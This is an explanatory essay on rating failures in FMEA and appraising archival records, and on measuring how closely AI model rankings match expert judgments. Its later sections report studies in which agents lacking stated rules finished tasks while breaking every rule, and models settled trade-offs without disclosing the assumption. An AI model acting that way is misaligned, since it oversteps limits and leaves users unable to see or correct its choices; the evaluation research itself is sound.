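If the priority is High, the team must either improve the controls or explain in writing why the existing ones are good enough. It should do the same for Medium, and may act on Low. The labels describe how urgently the team should act, not the risk itself.

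Severity counts most in the table, then occurrence, then detection. Barsalou shows the difference with three failures that all have an RPN of 100:

| S | O | D | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 | High |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 100 | Medium |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 100 | Low |

To find out whether the new method would save work, Barsalou generated 10,000 random combinations of ratings. An RPN threshold of 100 would have required action on 5,141 of them. The table marked 3,199 as High and about 5,300 as either High or Medium, so a company would save work only if it took no action on the Mediums. The new method changes which failures get attention more than how many do. The table gave High priority to 249 combinations that would not have required action under the RPN threshold, and Low priority to 625 that would have.

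Real worksheets are not random. *An Intelligent Framework for Implementing AIAG–VDA FMEA and Action Priority (AP) Assessment* (Oancea, Ionescu and colleagues, 2026) reports an analysis of laser cutting in which 4% of the failures were rated High, 29% Medium and 67% Low. After the team standardised the cutting settings and improved inspections, it rated every failure Low. Such a result depends on the raters' judgement of how much their own improvements have helped.

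The table gives both the gate, rated 10, 2 and 3, and the control-room heater a Low priority, so the two failures are still tied, as they were under the RPN. The older rule about severities of 9 and 10 would have made the team look at the gate, but the table leaves action on it optional. Every failure with an occurrence rating of 1 is Low, even if it could kill someone and nobody could detect it in advance. The priorities therefore depend heavily on the team's judgment of very rare events, about which it probably has little data.

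The bands also create sudden jumps. The gate's priority would still be Low if the team rated its occurrence 3, but a rating of 4 would make it High, skipping Medium. Yet raising the gate's severity from 9 to 10 would make no difference, because both ratings fall in the same band.

Another complaint is that the table has five bands for severity and occurrence but only four for detection. Panyukov, Nenashev and colleagues (2024), in *Improvement of the Risk Assessment System*, proposed two replacement tables with equal numbers of bands. The choice between such tables depends partly on how much each rating should count, so arithmetic alone cannot settle it. The car industry has not settled on one method, as the 2021 version of SAE International's FMEA standard introduced Action Priority but still allows the RPN.

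### What the worksheet leaves out

All these methods start from ratings, and the ratings depend on decisions that the worksheet may not record.

The team first has to decide which harms count. For manufacturing processes, the joint handbook covers effects on the company's own plant, the customer's plant and the end user, which leaves out people who live next to the factory. VDA QMC also recommends FMEA to avoid the cost of recalls and warranty claims, so a team may reasonably treat a very expensive fault as severe even if it cannot hurt anyone. At the Rivers Board, the engineers would have to decide whether a flooded field is serious damage or something farmers below a dam should expect. They might all give the same answer without discussing it, because they know how their employer has treated such floods before.

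They also have to decide which safeguards to rely on. Suppose the dam has a second gate that can release the water if the first one sticks. If the team assumes the second gate will work, the first failure means a repair bill rather than a flood. The Department of Defense told analysts to treat each failure as the only one in the system, which favours assuming that the second gate works. But if nobody would notice the first failure, the analyst had to consider a second one as well, and if a safeguard depended on an operator, the analyst was supposed to consider what would happen if the operator did the wrong thing. A severity rating of 4 or 10 does not by itself show which of these assumptions the team made. Giving each gate its own row also doesn't show that one power cut could stop both, and Barsalou lists failures that need several events to coincide as a known weakness of FMEA.

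Teams often write their own severity scales, and Renu warns that raters will disagree about what counts as "severe" unless the definitions are thoroughly quantified. Even with a careful definition, people fill in examples from memory. Engineers who lived through a fatal flood may save their 10s for something similar, while a team with no such memory may give a 10 to a crushed hand. One engineer who commented on Wheeler's column noticed that people also avoid very high and very low scores, so the ratings bunch in the middle. Teams can pick up such habits from old worksheets, which Barsalou advises them to consult without copying the ratings. Separate teams may therefore rate the same failure differently, which is one reason researchers compare their ratings.

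Finally, the team decides which failures are not worth listing. Some teams do this explicitly, like the laser-cutting team described by Oancea and colleagues, which stated that its analysis excluded welding, painting and final assembly. The Department of Defense required contractors to list the items they had left out and explain why. It also asked for all "predictable" failure modes, but people differ about what is predictable. The Board's engineers might readily include a seized bearing, argue about vandalism, and never mention an operator who ignores an order to open the gate because the last three orders were false alarms. If they dismiss that possibility in conversation, or nobody thinks of it, it doesn't get a row in the worksheet and is never rated. A tester who gives a model the finished worksheet and asks it to rate the failures has already told it which ones the experts thought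 worth considering.

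## Building an expert standard to judge the model by

A tester can conclude little from a model's agreement with experts without knowing how often the experts agree with each other. If a model gives the same severity rating as an experienced engineer for 70% of the failures on a worksheet, it has done badly if a second engineer would match the first on 95% of them, but better than that second engineer if the two would match on only 65%.

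### Two hospital teams analyse the same process

Shebl (2010) measured this in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* by recruiting two teams of seven staff from one English hospital trust. Over four 90-minute meetings, each team analysed how the hospitals used vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing. The teams mapped much the same steps, and each listed 50 possible failures. Only 17 failures appeared on both lists, and none appeared in both teams' top five.

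They also scored the shared failures very differently:

| Failure on both lists | Team 1's RPN | Team 2's RPN |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor does not check the test results | 168 | 280 |
| Nurse gives a dose at the wrong time | 100 | 576 |
| No doctor writes the prescription | 96 | 80 |
| Drug goes to the wrong patient | 12 | 168 |

Team 2 gave the higher RPN to 16 of the 17 shared failures. With the cut-off of 125 from ASQ's tablet example, team 1 would have had to act on one of the 17 and team 2 on 16. Team 1 gave its lowest score to treating the wrong patient.

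Some of the difference probably came from who was on each team. Team 2 had four pharmacists and included a pharmacy review twice in the process. Team 1 had a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step.

One pair of teams cannot show how much teams usually differ, and Shebl sometimes had to match failures that the teams had described at different levels of detail. Still, Shebl's design is better than comparing separate institutions. *A Case Study on Improving Intensive Care Unit (ICU) Services Reliability* reports 378 potential failures in one hospital's unit and 184 in another's, but those units may have had different problems.

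Even two teams together can miss many failures. If both had drawn their failures at random from one pool, an overlap of 17 between two lists of 50 would suggest a pool of about 147 (50 × 50 ÷ 17). Some failures are easier to think of than others, so the real number is probably higher. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compares the lists with three years of the trust's incident reports. Omitted doses were the most commonly reported failure, accounting for seven of the 22 relevant incidents, but neither team had listed them. A tester who used the teams' lists as the standard would have marked a model wrong for mentioning them.

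Incident reports are also an imperfect standard, because they contain only what staff noticed and chose to report. They also describe what happened, whereas an FMEA team imagines what could happen. Shebl and colleagues found that the staff who reported incidents rated the harm as minor or nil, while the teams mostly gave the corresponding failures severities of 5 to 7. Both could be right, since a nurse may catch a mistake before it causes the harm the team imagined.

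### What is known about archivists

Figures for archivists are scarcer, partly because archivists have rarely appraised the same records separately and compared the results. The New York Public Library came close in 1987, when it tried a numerical version of Boles and Young's scheme with 38 weighted questions. Sink (1990) recounts in *Appraisal* that three supervisors set the weights. They gave scarcity a high weight and conservation costs a low one, because the library had a well-equipped conservation division. Staff members then scored collections of their own choosing, so the exercise could not show whether two of them would score the same collection alike. Most of them hated it. Sink later regretted that the whole staff had not debated the weights, which would have revealed where they agreed and disagreed.

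*Designing Expert Systems for Archival Evaluation and Processing of Computer Mediated Communications* (Gilliland, 2016) describes an attempt in the 1990s to write down what appraisal experts know, in order to build a program that would pick out university emails worth keeping. Gilliland identified experts by counting citations in the archival literature, then asked them to name others. Eight agreed to take part. From their interviews and letters she drew 45 principles and rules of thumb, only two of which all eight had expressed.

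That result probably exaggerates the disagreement. Gilliland asked open-ended questions, and an expert who does not mention a principle may still accept it when someone else does. She also found her experts through a citation count and experts' recommendations, which brought in people from different traditions and kinds of archive. Two archivists can also cite different principles but keep the same letters. Her study shows that a tester cannot assume a shared list of criteria, but it does not show how often archivists would make the same decision. To measure that, the tester has to give the same records to at least two archivists.

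### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure, the percentage of matching answers, overstates a model's skill when most of the answers are the same. If an archivist would destroy 90 of 100 records, a model that chose to destroy all 100 would agree with her 90% of the time without assessing any of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − E) ÷ (1 − E)

A is the proportion of items on which two raters agree, and E is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater gives each answer. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly, and 0 for the model that destroys everything, because A and E are then both 0.9.

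Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which makes little sense for severity ratings, where confusing a 9 with a 10 matters less than confusing it with a 2. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

κw = 1 − Σ(w × o) ÷ Σ(w × e)

For each possible pair of ratings, o is the number of items that received that pair, e is the number expected by chance, and w is the penalty. The penalty is zero when the ratings match, and testers often set it to the square of the distance between them.

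Suppose the experts and a model each sort 30 failures into low, medium and high, with ten in each category, and they disagree about six. Chance would put an average of 3⅓ failures in each of the nine combinations, so the total penalty expected by chance is 40. If all six disagreements are one step apart, each carries a penalty of 1, and κw is 1 − 6 ÷ 40, or 0.85. If all six confuse low with high, each carries a penalty of 4, and κw is 1 − 24 ÷ 40, or 0.40. Plain kappa would be 0.70 in both cases.

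MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* reproduces a common guide in which agreement values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial. These labels can't replace a human baseline, because a model with only moderate agreement may match the experts as well as they match each other.

The tester also needs to know how consistent the model's ratings are across repeated runs. In *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, Platt, Luchs and Nizamani (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o, now long superseded, rate the severity of usability faults on 30 websites in three separate sessions. The ratings matched exactly only about 56% of the time, but weighted kappa averaged 0.63 because the ratings were usually close from one session to the next. With only one run, a tester would have mistaken some of this random variation for disagreement with the experts.

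For rankings, the usual measure is Spearman's ρ (rho):

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. A value of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. When items tie, the tester gives them the average of the ranks they share and calculates an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks.

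The RPNs that Shebl's two teams gave their 17 shared failures have a ρ of about 0.4. A model with a ρ of 0.4 against team 2 would agree with team 2's ranking about as well as team 1 did, even though its score might look poor.

Because ρ uses only ranks, it ignores differences in level. A model that scored every failure two points too high could still have a ρ of 1, while its weighted kappa would fall. Reporting both helps distinguish a model that is too cautious from one that ranks failures differently.

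### The same score for different mistakes

A high ρ can still conceal a serious mistake. Suppose experts rank six records from 1, the most important, to 6, and two models rank the same records:

| Experts' rank | Model A's rank | Model B's rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 |

Model A is one place out on every record, so its squared differences add up to 6. Model B is two places out on the top record, one place out on each of the next two and correct on the rest, so its squared differences also add up to 6 (4 + 1 + 1). Both models therefore have a ρ of 1 − 36 ÷ 210, or 0.83.

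If the archive has room for only two records, model A's ranking keeps the two that the experts would have kept, though in the wrong order, while model B's discards the most important record. With room for three, model B's ranking keeps the right records and model A's loses the experts' third choice. Which model is better therefore depends on how many records the archive can keep. If the archive will use the ranking to decide what to destroy, the test should use the same cutoff.

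The test should also reflect how much harm each mistake would do. An archive that keeps a worthless series can reappraise it and throw it out later, but it can't recover a record it has destroyed. Leonard Rapport, who worked at the US National Archives from 1949 to 1984, doubted that the appraisals he was studying would ever approach perfection and concluded that the best appraisal was the one that did the least harm.

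A tester can weight errors by how serious they are. Suppose the archive considers losing a valuable record 50 times as bad as storing a worthless one. If one model wrongly keeps eight worthless records out of 100, and another wrongly keeps four worthless records and destroys four valuable ones, both are right 92 times. But the first model's errors add up to 8 penalty points, and the second's to 4 + 4 × 50, or 204. At that ratio, the archive should keep any record with more than a 1 in 51 chance of being valuable, so a model that keeps too much by the experts' standard may be doing what the archive would want.

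The choice of 50 is a judgment of importance. The archivists should settle it before they see the results, and the tester should check whether a different model comes out ahead at 10 or 200. Weighted kappa can include the same kind of judgment, because its penalties need not be symmetrical. An engineer might penalise rating a lethal failure as trivial far more heavily than the reverse.

Keeping too much can also do irreversible harm. Gilliland recounts how the University of Oregon's archives gave a professor 22,000 documents, including presidents' confidential correspondence about staff and students, before anyone had reviewed them individually. A single penalty for "kept unnecessarily" would make keeping those letters no worse an error than keeping a box of old invoices.

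### Whose judgments to use

The easiest standard to build is one expert's judgments. *Assisting the appraisal of e-mail records with automatic classification* reports that a program could learn to replicate, with reasonably high accuracy, an expert's decisions about which emails had business value. One expert's judgments are the right target if that expert will also use the results, since the aim is to infer what that person cares about. They are a poor basis for claims about archivists in general, because the tester cannot tell the expert's professional criteria from personal habits. Having the expert judge some items again a few weeks later would at least show how stable those habits are.

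A consensus panel removes some individual quirks, but its final answer hides how much the members disagreed. Suppose two engineers rate a failure 3 for severity and a third, who has seen it kill someone, rates it 10. Averaging gives about 5, which none of them believes. Discussion might bring everyone up to 10, or the two might talk their colleague down. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis: an empirical analysis of failure mode scoring procedures*, found that consensus and calculated scores ranked failures differently, and that individual members' scores varied considerably. They thought consensus might suit FMEA best because it brings such differences into the open. A tester can see those differences only by collecting each person's scores before the discussion starts.

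Teams do not always keep those early scores in the version they use. In *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis*, a Singapore hospital that was planning a home dialysis programme and a London hospital with decades of experience carried out the analysis independently and then adjusted it together. The adjusted version cannot serve as a baseline for a model working alone, because it combines the judgment of two hospitals, though it may be the better guide for patients' safety.

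The remaining option is to keep the full spread of opinions. Gilliland considered a Delphi process, in which experts answer questionnaires over several rounds and revise their answers after reading an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons. She noted that it could have produced a single set of rules for her program, but that she would have lost the range of views she wanted to study. Keeping that range can make the test too easy, because if experts' severity ratings run from 2 to 9, almost any rating the model gives will fall within it.

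A fairer way to use the spread is to leave out one expert at a time and compare both that expert and the model with the remaining experts. If the model agrees with the remaining experts about as closely as the left-out experts do, it is behaving like another member of the group. This method still gives an ill-informed expert as much influence as a good one.

### One right class or several

Sentencing raises a further problem because a record may fit more than one class in the schedule. The Rivers Board's annotated photocopy, for example, fitted the classes for both reference copies and safety advice. If the tester accepts only one class, a model loses marks for choices that a competent archivist might have made, but if the tester accepts any defensible class, a model can score well by luck. With six classes, three of them acceptable, random guessing would succeed half the time. This decision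 heavily affects how successful a model looks at a place like Te Papa, where the model's usual error was to choose a defensible class.

Archivists should list the acceptable classes before they see the model's answer, since a well-written explanation can make almost any class seem defensible. They should also mark which of those classes lead to the record's destruction. Two classes may be equally reasonable readings of the schedule, but a wrong choice between them matters far more if only one preserves the record.

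### Past decisions or fresh ratings

Past decisions are plentiful, and the people who made them faced the consequences. But the decisions also reflect old mistakes, old retention schedules and facts no longer in the file. The records that archivists destroyed no longer exist, so a collection of surviving files contains few examples of correct destruction, and a model that kept everything would do well on it.

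Fresh ratings let the tester control what everyone sees. The experts can rate items without knowing what the model or their colleagues answered. But they may judge an isolated item less well than they would at work. When Gilliland asked university archivists to check individual emails, they had trouble judging them accurately, especially the technical ones. Fresh ratings also take a lot of staff time. *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (Westgard, 2012) quotes an estimate of 96 staff hours for a typical healthcare FMEA, and a baseline requires at least two FMEAs.

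### Two comparisons with a human baseline

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) combined past decisions with new ones. Two specialists separately reviewed each of 300 cases from a public hospital in Johannesburg, then agreed on a diagnosis before seeing the one the ward had recorded. After seeing it, they scored an answer from one randomly chosen model.

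Ten models had diagnosed the cases, producing far more answers than the specialists could score. Bassett and colleagues therefore used a jury of three models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to score them against the specialists' diagnoses. To find out how closely two human panels would agree on the same task, they had a second expert panel rescore 30 of the answers. Like the jury, that panel saw the specialists' diagnosis and reasoning and the model's answer, but no patient file. This makes the comparison fair, though 30 answers make a small baseline.

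Bassett and colleagues report that the jury was stable and reliable in all their tests. They also adjusted its scores to the first panels' using isotonic regression, which can raise or lower scores but cannot reverse their order. This corrects a difference in level but leaves most differences in order. The second panel's scores had no such adjustment, so it is better to compare them with the jury's unadjusted scores, which Bassett and colleagues also report.

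All ten models scored higher on average than the ward. If the ward's diagnoses had been the standard, a model would have lost marks each time it correctly disagreed with the ward. The specialists made mistakes too. Bassett and colleagues sent the 20 cases on which the models and the specialists disagreed most to more senior panels, whose verdicts suggested that the models' combined diagnosis was better. These were extreme cases, so they do not show that the specialists were usually wrong. Rechecking only disagreements also favours the model, because it can raise the model's score but not lower it. A tester should recheck some agreements as well, in case the model and the experts made the same mistake.

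*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares models with experts at judging research papers. For each of 24 papers on whether a particular virus causes breast cancer, three experts answered questions about the quality of the evidence without seeing the models' answers. At least two of the three chose the same option on 92% of the multiple-choice questions. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only 0.34.

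The researchers concluded that alpha was misleading with so few raters and replaced it with the average proportion of matching pairs, which doesn't correct for chance. The 92% figure is also misleading, because at least two of three people always agree on a yes-or-no question, and with four equally popular options at least two would agree by chance 62.5% of the time.

To test each model, the researchers added its answers to the three experts' and checked whether agreement in the group fell. It did not fall detectably for GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Two Gemini models were more lenient than the experts in judging whether a paper met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. The test is fairly easy to pass because three of the six pairs in the enlarged group are still pairs of experts. If the experts matched each other 70% of the time and a model matched them only 50%, the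 group's average agreement would fall only to 60%.

The models struggled most persistently to appraise a study's methods and spot contradictions within a paper, but the researchers could not compare the models' error rate directly with the experts'. For contradictions, one trainee supplied the human answers, which the team then discussed. No second person answered those questions independently, so the study cannot show whether the models missed more contradictions than another human reader would have.

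## Writing the instruction, and what models supply when it is incomplete

Once the experts have ranked the items, the tester has to decide how much to tell the model about their criteria. An instruction that lists every criterion tests only whether the model can apply them, while a good score without any stated criteria may mean only that the model's default ranking happens to match the experts'. Testers can learn more by trying several instructions and seeing which ones improve the ranking.

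### Five versions of one request

Suppose an archivist has ranked 30 items from the Rivers Board's papers. The tester gives a model the same items five times, in separate conversations, and adds something to the instruction each time:

| Version | Addition |
|---|---|
| 1. Bare request | "Rank these records by importance." |
| 2. Purpose | "We are deciding which ones to preserve permanently." |
| 3. Role | "Rank them as a state archivist would." |
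| 4. Criteria | "Consider evidence of major decisions, uniqueness, likely use and storage cost." |
| 5. Anchored scales | "Score uniqueness 5 if the information survives nowhere else and 1 if we hold another copy", and so on for each criterion |

The bare request measures salience. If the model's ranking moves closer to the archivist's at version 2, which states the purpose, the model has inferred some of her criteria from that purpose. An improvement at version 3, which mentions an archivist, suggests that the model had learned archival doctrine but did not apply it without that cue. If the ranking improves only at version 4, which states the criteria, the model can use them but did not supply them itself.

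An improvement at version 5 means the model had the right criteria but disagreed with the archivist about how much of each quality a record had. Anchors may mainly correct scores that are consistently higher or lower than the archivist's. If so, weighted kappa will rise while Spearman's ρ barely changes. If the model still agrees with the archivist less than a second archivist does, the list of criteria may be incomplete, or the archivists may know things that are not in the records.

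The order of the additions affects the result. If the purpose has already led the model to apply archival doctrine, adding the role will change nothing, even though it might have helped on its own, so the tester should also try the role without the purpose. Added length alone can also shift a ranking, which the tester can check by adding irrelevant sentences of the same length. The second archivist should also rank the items from the bare request to provide a baseline.

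The tester also has to make sure that the model can't find the missing information elsewhere. A folder named "permanent retention" would give away the answer at version 1. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) faced a similar risk in *AM-Bench*, where they removed information from 48 computer tasks. They compared the full and reduced versions of each task, including the tools' descriptions and error messages, to see what an agent could still find out. They also scored every version against the same complete set of requirements, as a tester of rankings should.

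### Changing the setting

A model could do well on all five versions out of habit. To check for this, the tester can keep the items and change the setting. If the Rivers Board's papers were going to a museum of medicine, an archivist there would probably move the letters about flood injuries up and the minutes about reservoir levels down. In engineering, the same pump could supply a garden fountain or deliver a drug to a hospital patient. Running slowly would hardly matter in the fountain but could kill the patient.

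Experts in each setting rank the items, and so does the model. The tester then calculates:

Sensitivity = average ρ with the right setting's experts − average ρ with the other setting's experts

Suppose a model gives the same ranking for both institutions, and that ranking has a ρ of 0.8 with the state archivist's and 0.3 with the museum archivist's. The model's average correlation is 0.55 both with the matching institution's archivist and with the other institution's, so its sensitivity is zero despite the 0.8. Another model might average 0.65 with the matching archivists and 0.35 with the others, for a sensitivity of 0.30. Rankings from a second expert in each setting can show how high a good score would be.

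Two refinements make the result easier to interpret. The first is to include a change that ought not to matter, such as renaming the town, because a model that reorders its list after any change is not responding to the setting. The second is to keep the institution the same and change a local fact, since naming a medical museum may only make the model recall a different doctrine. For example, a full run of the district's newspaper could survive in one version but not in the other. The flood letters should rank higher when it doesn't survive, and the model could not have learned this from a manual because the district is invented.

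Filling gaps out of habit, as models did with Literal Lisa, can work for one question and fail for the next. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave AI research agents, which search for sources and write reports, complete questions and versions with details removed. When they cut "moderate-to-severe" from a question about a drug for eczema, one agent's report covered severe cases anyway and kept its perfect score. When they cut the reference to tonsil surgery from a question about treating bleeding, the same agent wrote largely about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

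A tester also can't find missing criteria just by checking whether a model's answers vary, because the model can interpret "important" the same way every time. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports that all ten attempts produced equivalent programs on 50.3% to 73.0% of incomplete programming tasks, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

### Which omissions models make up for

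Yang and colleagues used a simpler design than the five versions. Each prompt either stated a requirement or left it out. They collected 60 requirements, 20 each for giving travel advice, describing products and explaining computer code. These came from existing prompts, model-generated ideas and an analysis of smaller models' mistakes. They included only requirements that at least one of three human reviewers considered important. Each prompt stated ten of its task's 20 requirements, and they rotated the selection so that each requirement appeared in half of the task's prompts.

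They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, all since superseded. Leaving out a requirement reduced the rate at which the models met it by an average of 22.6%. The overall figure of 41.1% for omitted requirements that the models still met almost every time breaks down as follows:

| Kind of requirement | Omitted but met at least 98% of the time |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
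| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Applies only in some situations | 22.9% |

The format figure is based on only five requirements. The last figure probably overstates how well the models did, because the automatic check counted a conditional requirement as met whenever it did not apply.

Developers were not good at spotting which requirements they needed to state. Without being told, the models met 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts, but only 21.5% of those that came from analysing mistakes. Part of that gap is due to how the second group was collected, since it came from smaller models' mistakes. But developers also seem to have written down mostly general rules, since only 14.3% of the requirements in existing prompts were conditional, compared with 40% of the full set.

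When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, performance also fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of omitted requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. An archive that tests a short instruction on one model would therefore need to repeat the test after every update.

Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because models follow each one less reliably when a prompt contains many. The models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but compliance also fell for others with no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples fell by 81.3%. If a model does worse with long anchored scales than with a short list of criteria, the cause may be the length of the instruction rather than the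 scales.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern when they added health advice and lesson planning, where 25.1% of the omitted requirements were ones that models almost always met. They also found it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now an old model too.

Nobody appears to have run this experiment on criteria of importance, so we can only infer that they behave like conditional requirements. For example, "keep an annotated copy if the notes contain something found nowhere else" affects very few records, and "rate a stuck gate 10 if people live downstream" depends on where the dam is. General criteria, such as keeping signed board minutes, should be easier for a model to supply. If the inference is right, models will match experts on the obvious items but miss the exceptions, and a high average score could hide those misses.

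Wen and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. Removing users' preferences, which include their criteria for evaluating options, usually hurt the agents' reports less than removing the scope or technical terms. But those preferences also include the format of the answer, which models tend to guess well.

Exceptions are also hard to catch in a small test. Yang and colleagues give a formula for the number of examples someone must inspect to have a probability P of seeing at least one violation:

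N = log(1 − P) ÷ log(1 − p)

Here p is the chance that any one example reveals the problem. If a criterion applies to one record in five and the model ignores it half the time, p is 0.1, and a tester needs 29 records for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake. With ten records, the tester would miss it 35% of the time.

### Newer models and missing rules

Huang and colleagues ran newer models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, on tasks such as setting directory permissions and writing reports from access logs. They paired each of five models with four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The results with information missing were:

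| Information missing | Finished the task | Obeyed all the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules about what is allowed | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal usually stopped the agents from finishing, so the user would notice that something was wrong. When the rules were missing, the agents finished as often as before, and every finished task broke a rule. A request to rank records without criteria is more like the second case. The prompt includes the records and the instruction to produce a list, so the user gets a complete ranking with no sign of a problem.

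The agents could follow an undisclosed rule only through caution or luck, so the 4.7% figure does not measure how well they infer rules. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested inference more fairly, using unstated constraints that an agent could discover by exploring its surroundings. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the 205 scenarios.

A model's performance on complete instructions may also be a poor guide to how it handles incomplete ones. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the two versions of GPT-5.6 did best of the five models when they had all the information, but came fourth and fifth on average when some of it was missing or ambiguous.

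### Criteria without a trade-off

Even the fifth version of the archivist's request, which defines each score, doesn't specify how much weight uniqueness should have relative to likely use. Boles and Young also left their factors unweighted, whereas engineers' Action Priority table settles such trade-offs in advance.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, use the term "silent value completion" for cases where a model settles such a trade-off by choosing a winner that the criteria do not determine, without stating the extra assumption this choice requires. The term describes the answer, not the model's reasoning or intentions.

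To check whether criteria determine a winner, Pan and colleagues consider every set of weights the instruction allows. For each set they calculate:

gap = Σ (weight × difference in score)

Suppose the archive has room for either the flood letters or a set of flood photographs. The letters score 5 for uniqueness and 2 for likely use, and the photographs score 3 and 5. The letters are ahead by 2 on uniqueness and behind by 3 on likely use. If uniqueness has weight w and likely use has weight 1 − w, the letters' weighted total minus the photographs' is 2w − 3(1 − w), or 5w − 3.

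If the archive requires only that uniqueness count for at least half, w can be anything from 0.5 to 1, and the gap runs from −0.5 to 2. Some permitted weights favour the photographs and others the letters, so the instruction doesn't determine a winner. If uniqueness must count for at least 70%, the gap runs from 0.5 to 2, and the letters win whatever the exact weight. The tester needs to calculate only the smallest and largest gaps. If both have the same sign, the instruction determines a winner.

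Pan and colleagues tested models on pairs of short answers to simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers. Each answer passed or failed five criteria that a program could verify. In one experiment, they showed six open-weight models only the results for each criterion. They told the models to pick a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and forbade majority voting. Running without extended reasoning, the models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts, where each answer was better on at least one criterion. In all 577 cases where a model kept its choice after the two answers swapped places, it had chosen the answer that passed more criteria. A model that did the same with records would choose one that is fairly good in three ways over one that is irreplaceable in a single way.

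With reasoning turned on, the models tested broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. Models that follow a rule well may still supply their own when they are given none. GPT-6.1-sol saw 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, for 400 judgments. It never picked a winner when it had the explicit rule, but it picked one 176 times when the instruction left the trade-off open. In 119 of those cases, it did not state the assumption behind its choice. The two conditions also used different answer formats, which may account for some of the difference.

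GPT-6.1-sol was more open about its assumptions when it compared ordinary chatbot answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. It chose a winner despite a conflict 36 times and stated its assumption in 29 of those cases. Choosing is reasonable, since someone who asks for a ranking wants one. But when the model doesn't state its assumption, an archivist who receives the list can't see that it put demand ahead of uniqueness. She could ask what rule it used, although regression on its ratings is a better check of whether it followed that rule.

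An explicit rule for trading off criteria does not guarantee the right ranking, because the model may score the individual criteria differently from people. Pan and colleagues took pairs of answers on which four people agreed that the criteria conflicted. Even with the rule, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 judgments. In all 16, its own scores showed no conflict, and it applied the rule to them correctly.

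People differ in the same way. Pan and colleagues looked at 2,707 comparisons in which the criterion scores clearly favored one answer. People's overall choices contradicted their own scores in only 0.6% of cases, but contradicted the average scores of three other people in 28.8%. Anchored scales may therefore matter as much as a rule for weighing the criteria.

### When models ask

A model that does not know which criterion the user has in mind could ask. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the improvement to expect from knowing the answer:

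value = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

In the museum folder example, a model might assign a 70% probability to the user being an archivist and 30% to her being a litigator. An archivist's list is worth 10 to an archivist and 2 to a litigator. A litigator's list is worth 10 to a litigator and 1 to an archivist. Without asking, the model should produce the archivist's list, which has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2, or 7.6. If it asks, it can always produce the right list, worth 10. Asking therefore adds 2.4, and the model should ask if interrupting the user would subtract less than that. If the model were 97% sure that the user was an archivist, asking would add only 0.24.

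Models seldom ask for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When simply given the question to answer, the models typically answered more than 95% of the time, and even those that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5% of ambiguous cases. The models asked even less often when given background passages. Attaching a folder of records could have the same effect.

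GPT-5.4 did somewhat better in Wen and colleagues' tests, asking for clarification in 12.6% to 18.1% of cases when the researchers removed the scope, technical terms and preferences together. When they removed only the preferences, none of the three agents asked in more than 2.1% of cases. Agents sometimes stated an assumption instead, but the reports in which they did so usually lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of a gap. Agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large, so this doesn't mean that stating assumptions is harmful.

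Agents also tend to ask about the wrong things. Huang and colleagues estimated what would have happened if someone had fully answered every question their agents asked. When the goal was missing, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the rules were missing, compliance would have risen only from 4.7% to 9.4%, because the agents rarely asked about rules. How often agents asked also depended on the harness. They asked in 26.6% of runs in one harness, while the averages for the other three were between 8.5% and 10.7%.

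*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that people working on a shared task seldom asked about ambiguous wording and usually acted on an assumption, while models sometimes did ask. Acting on assumptions is safer for two archivists in the same office than for a model that has just received a folder, because the model has less context.

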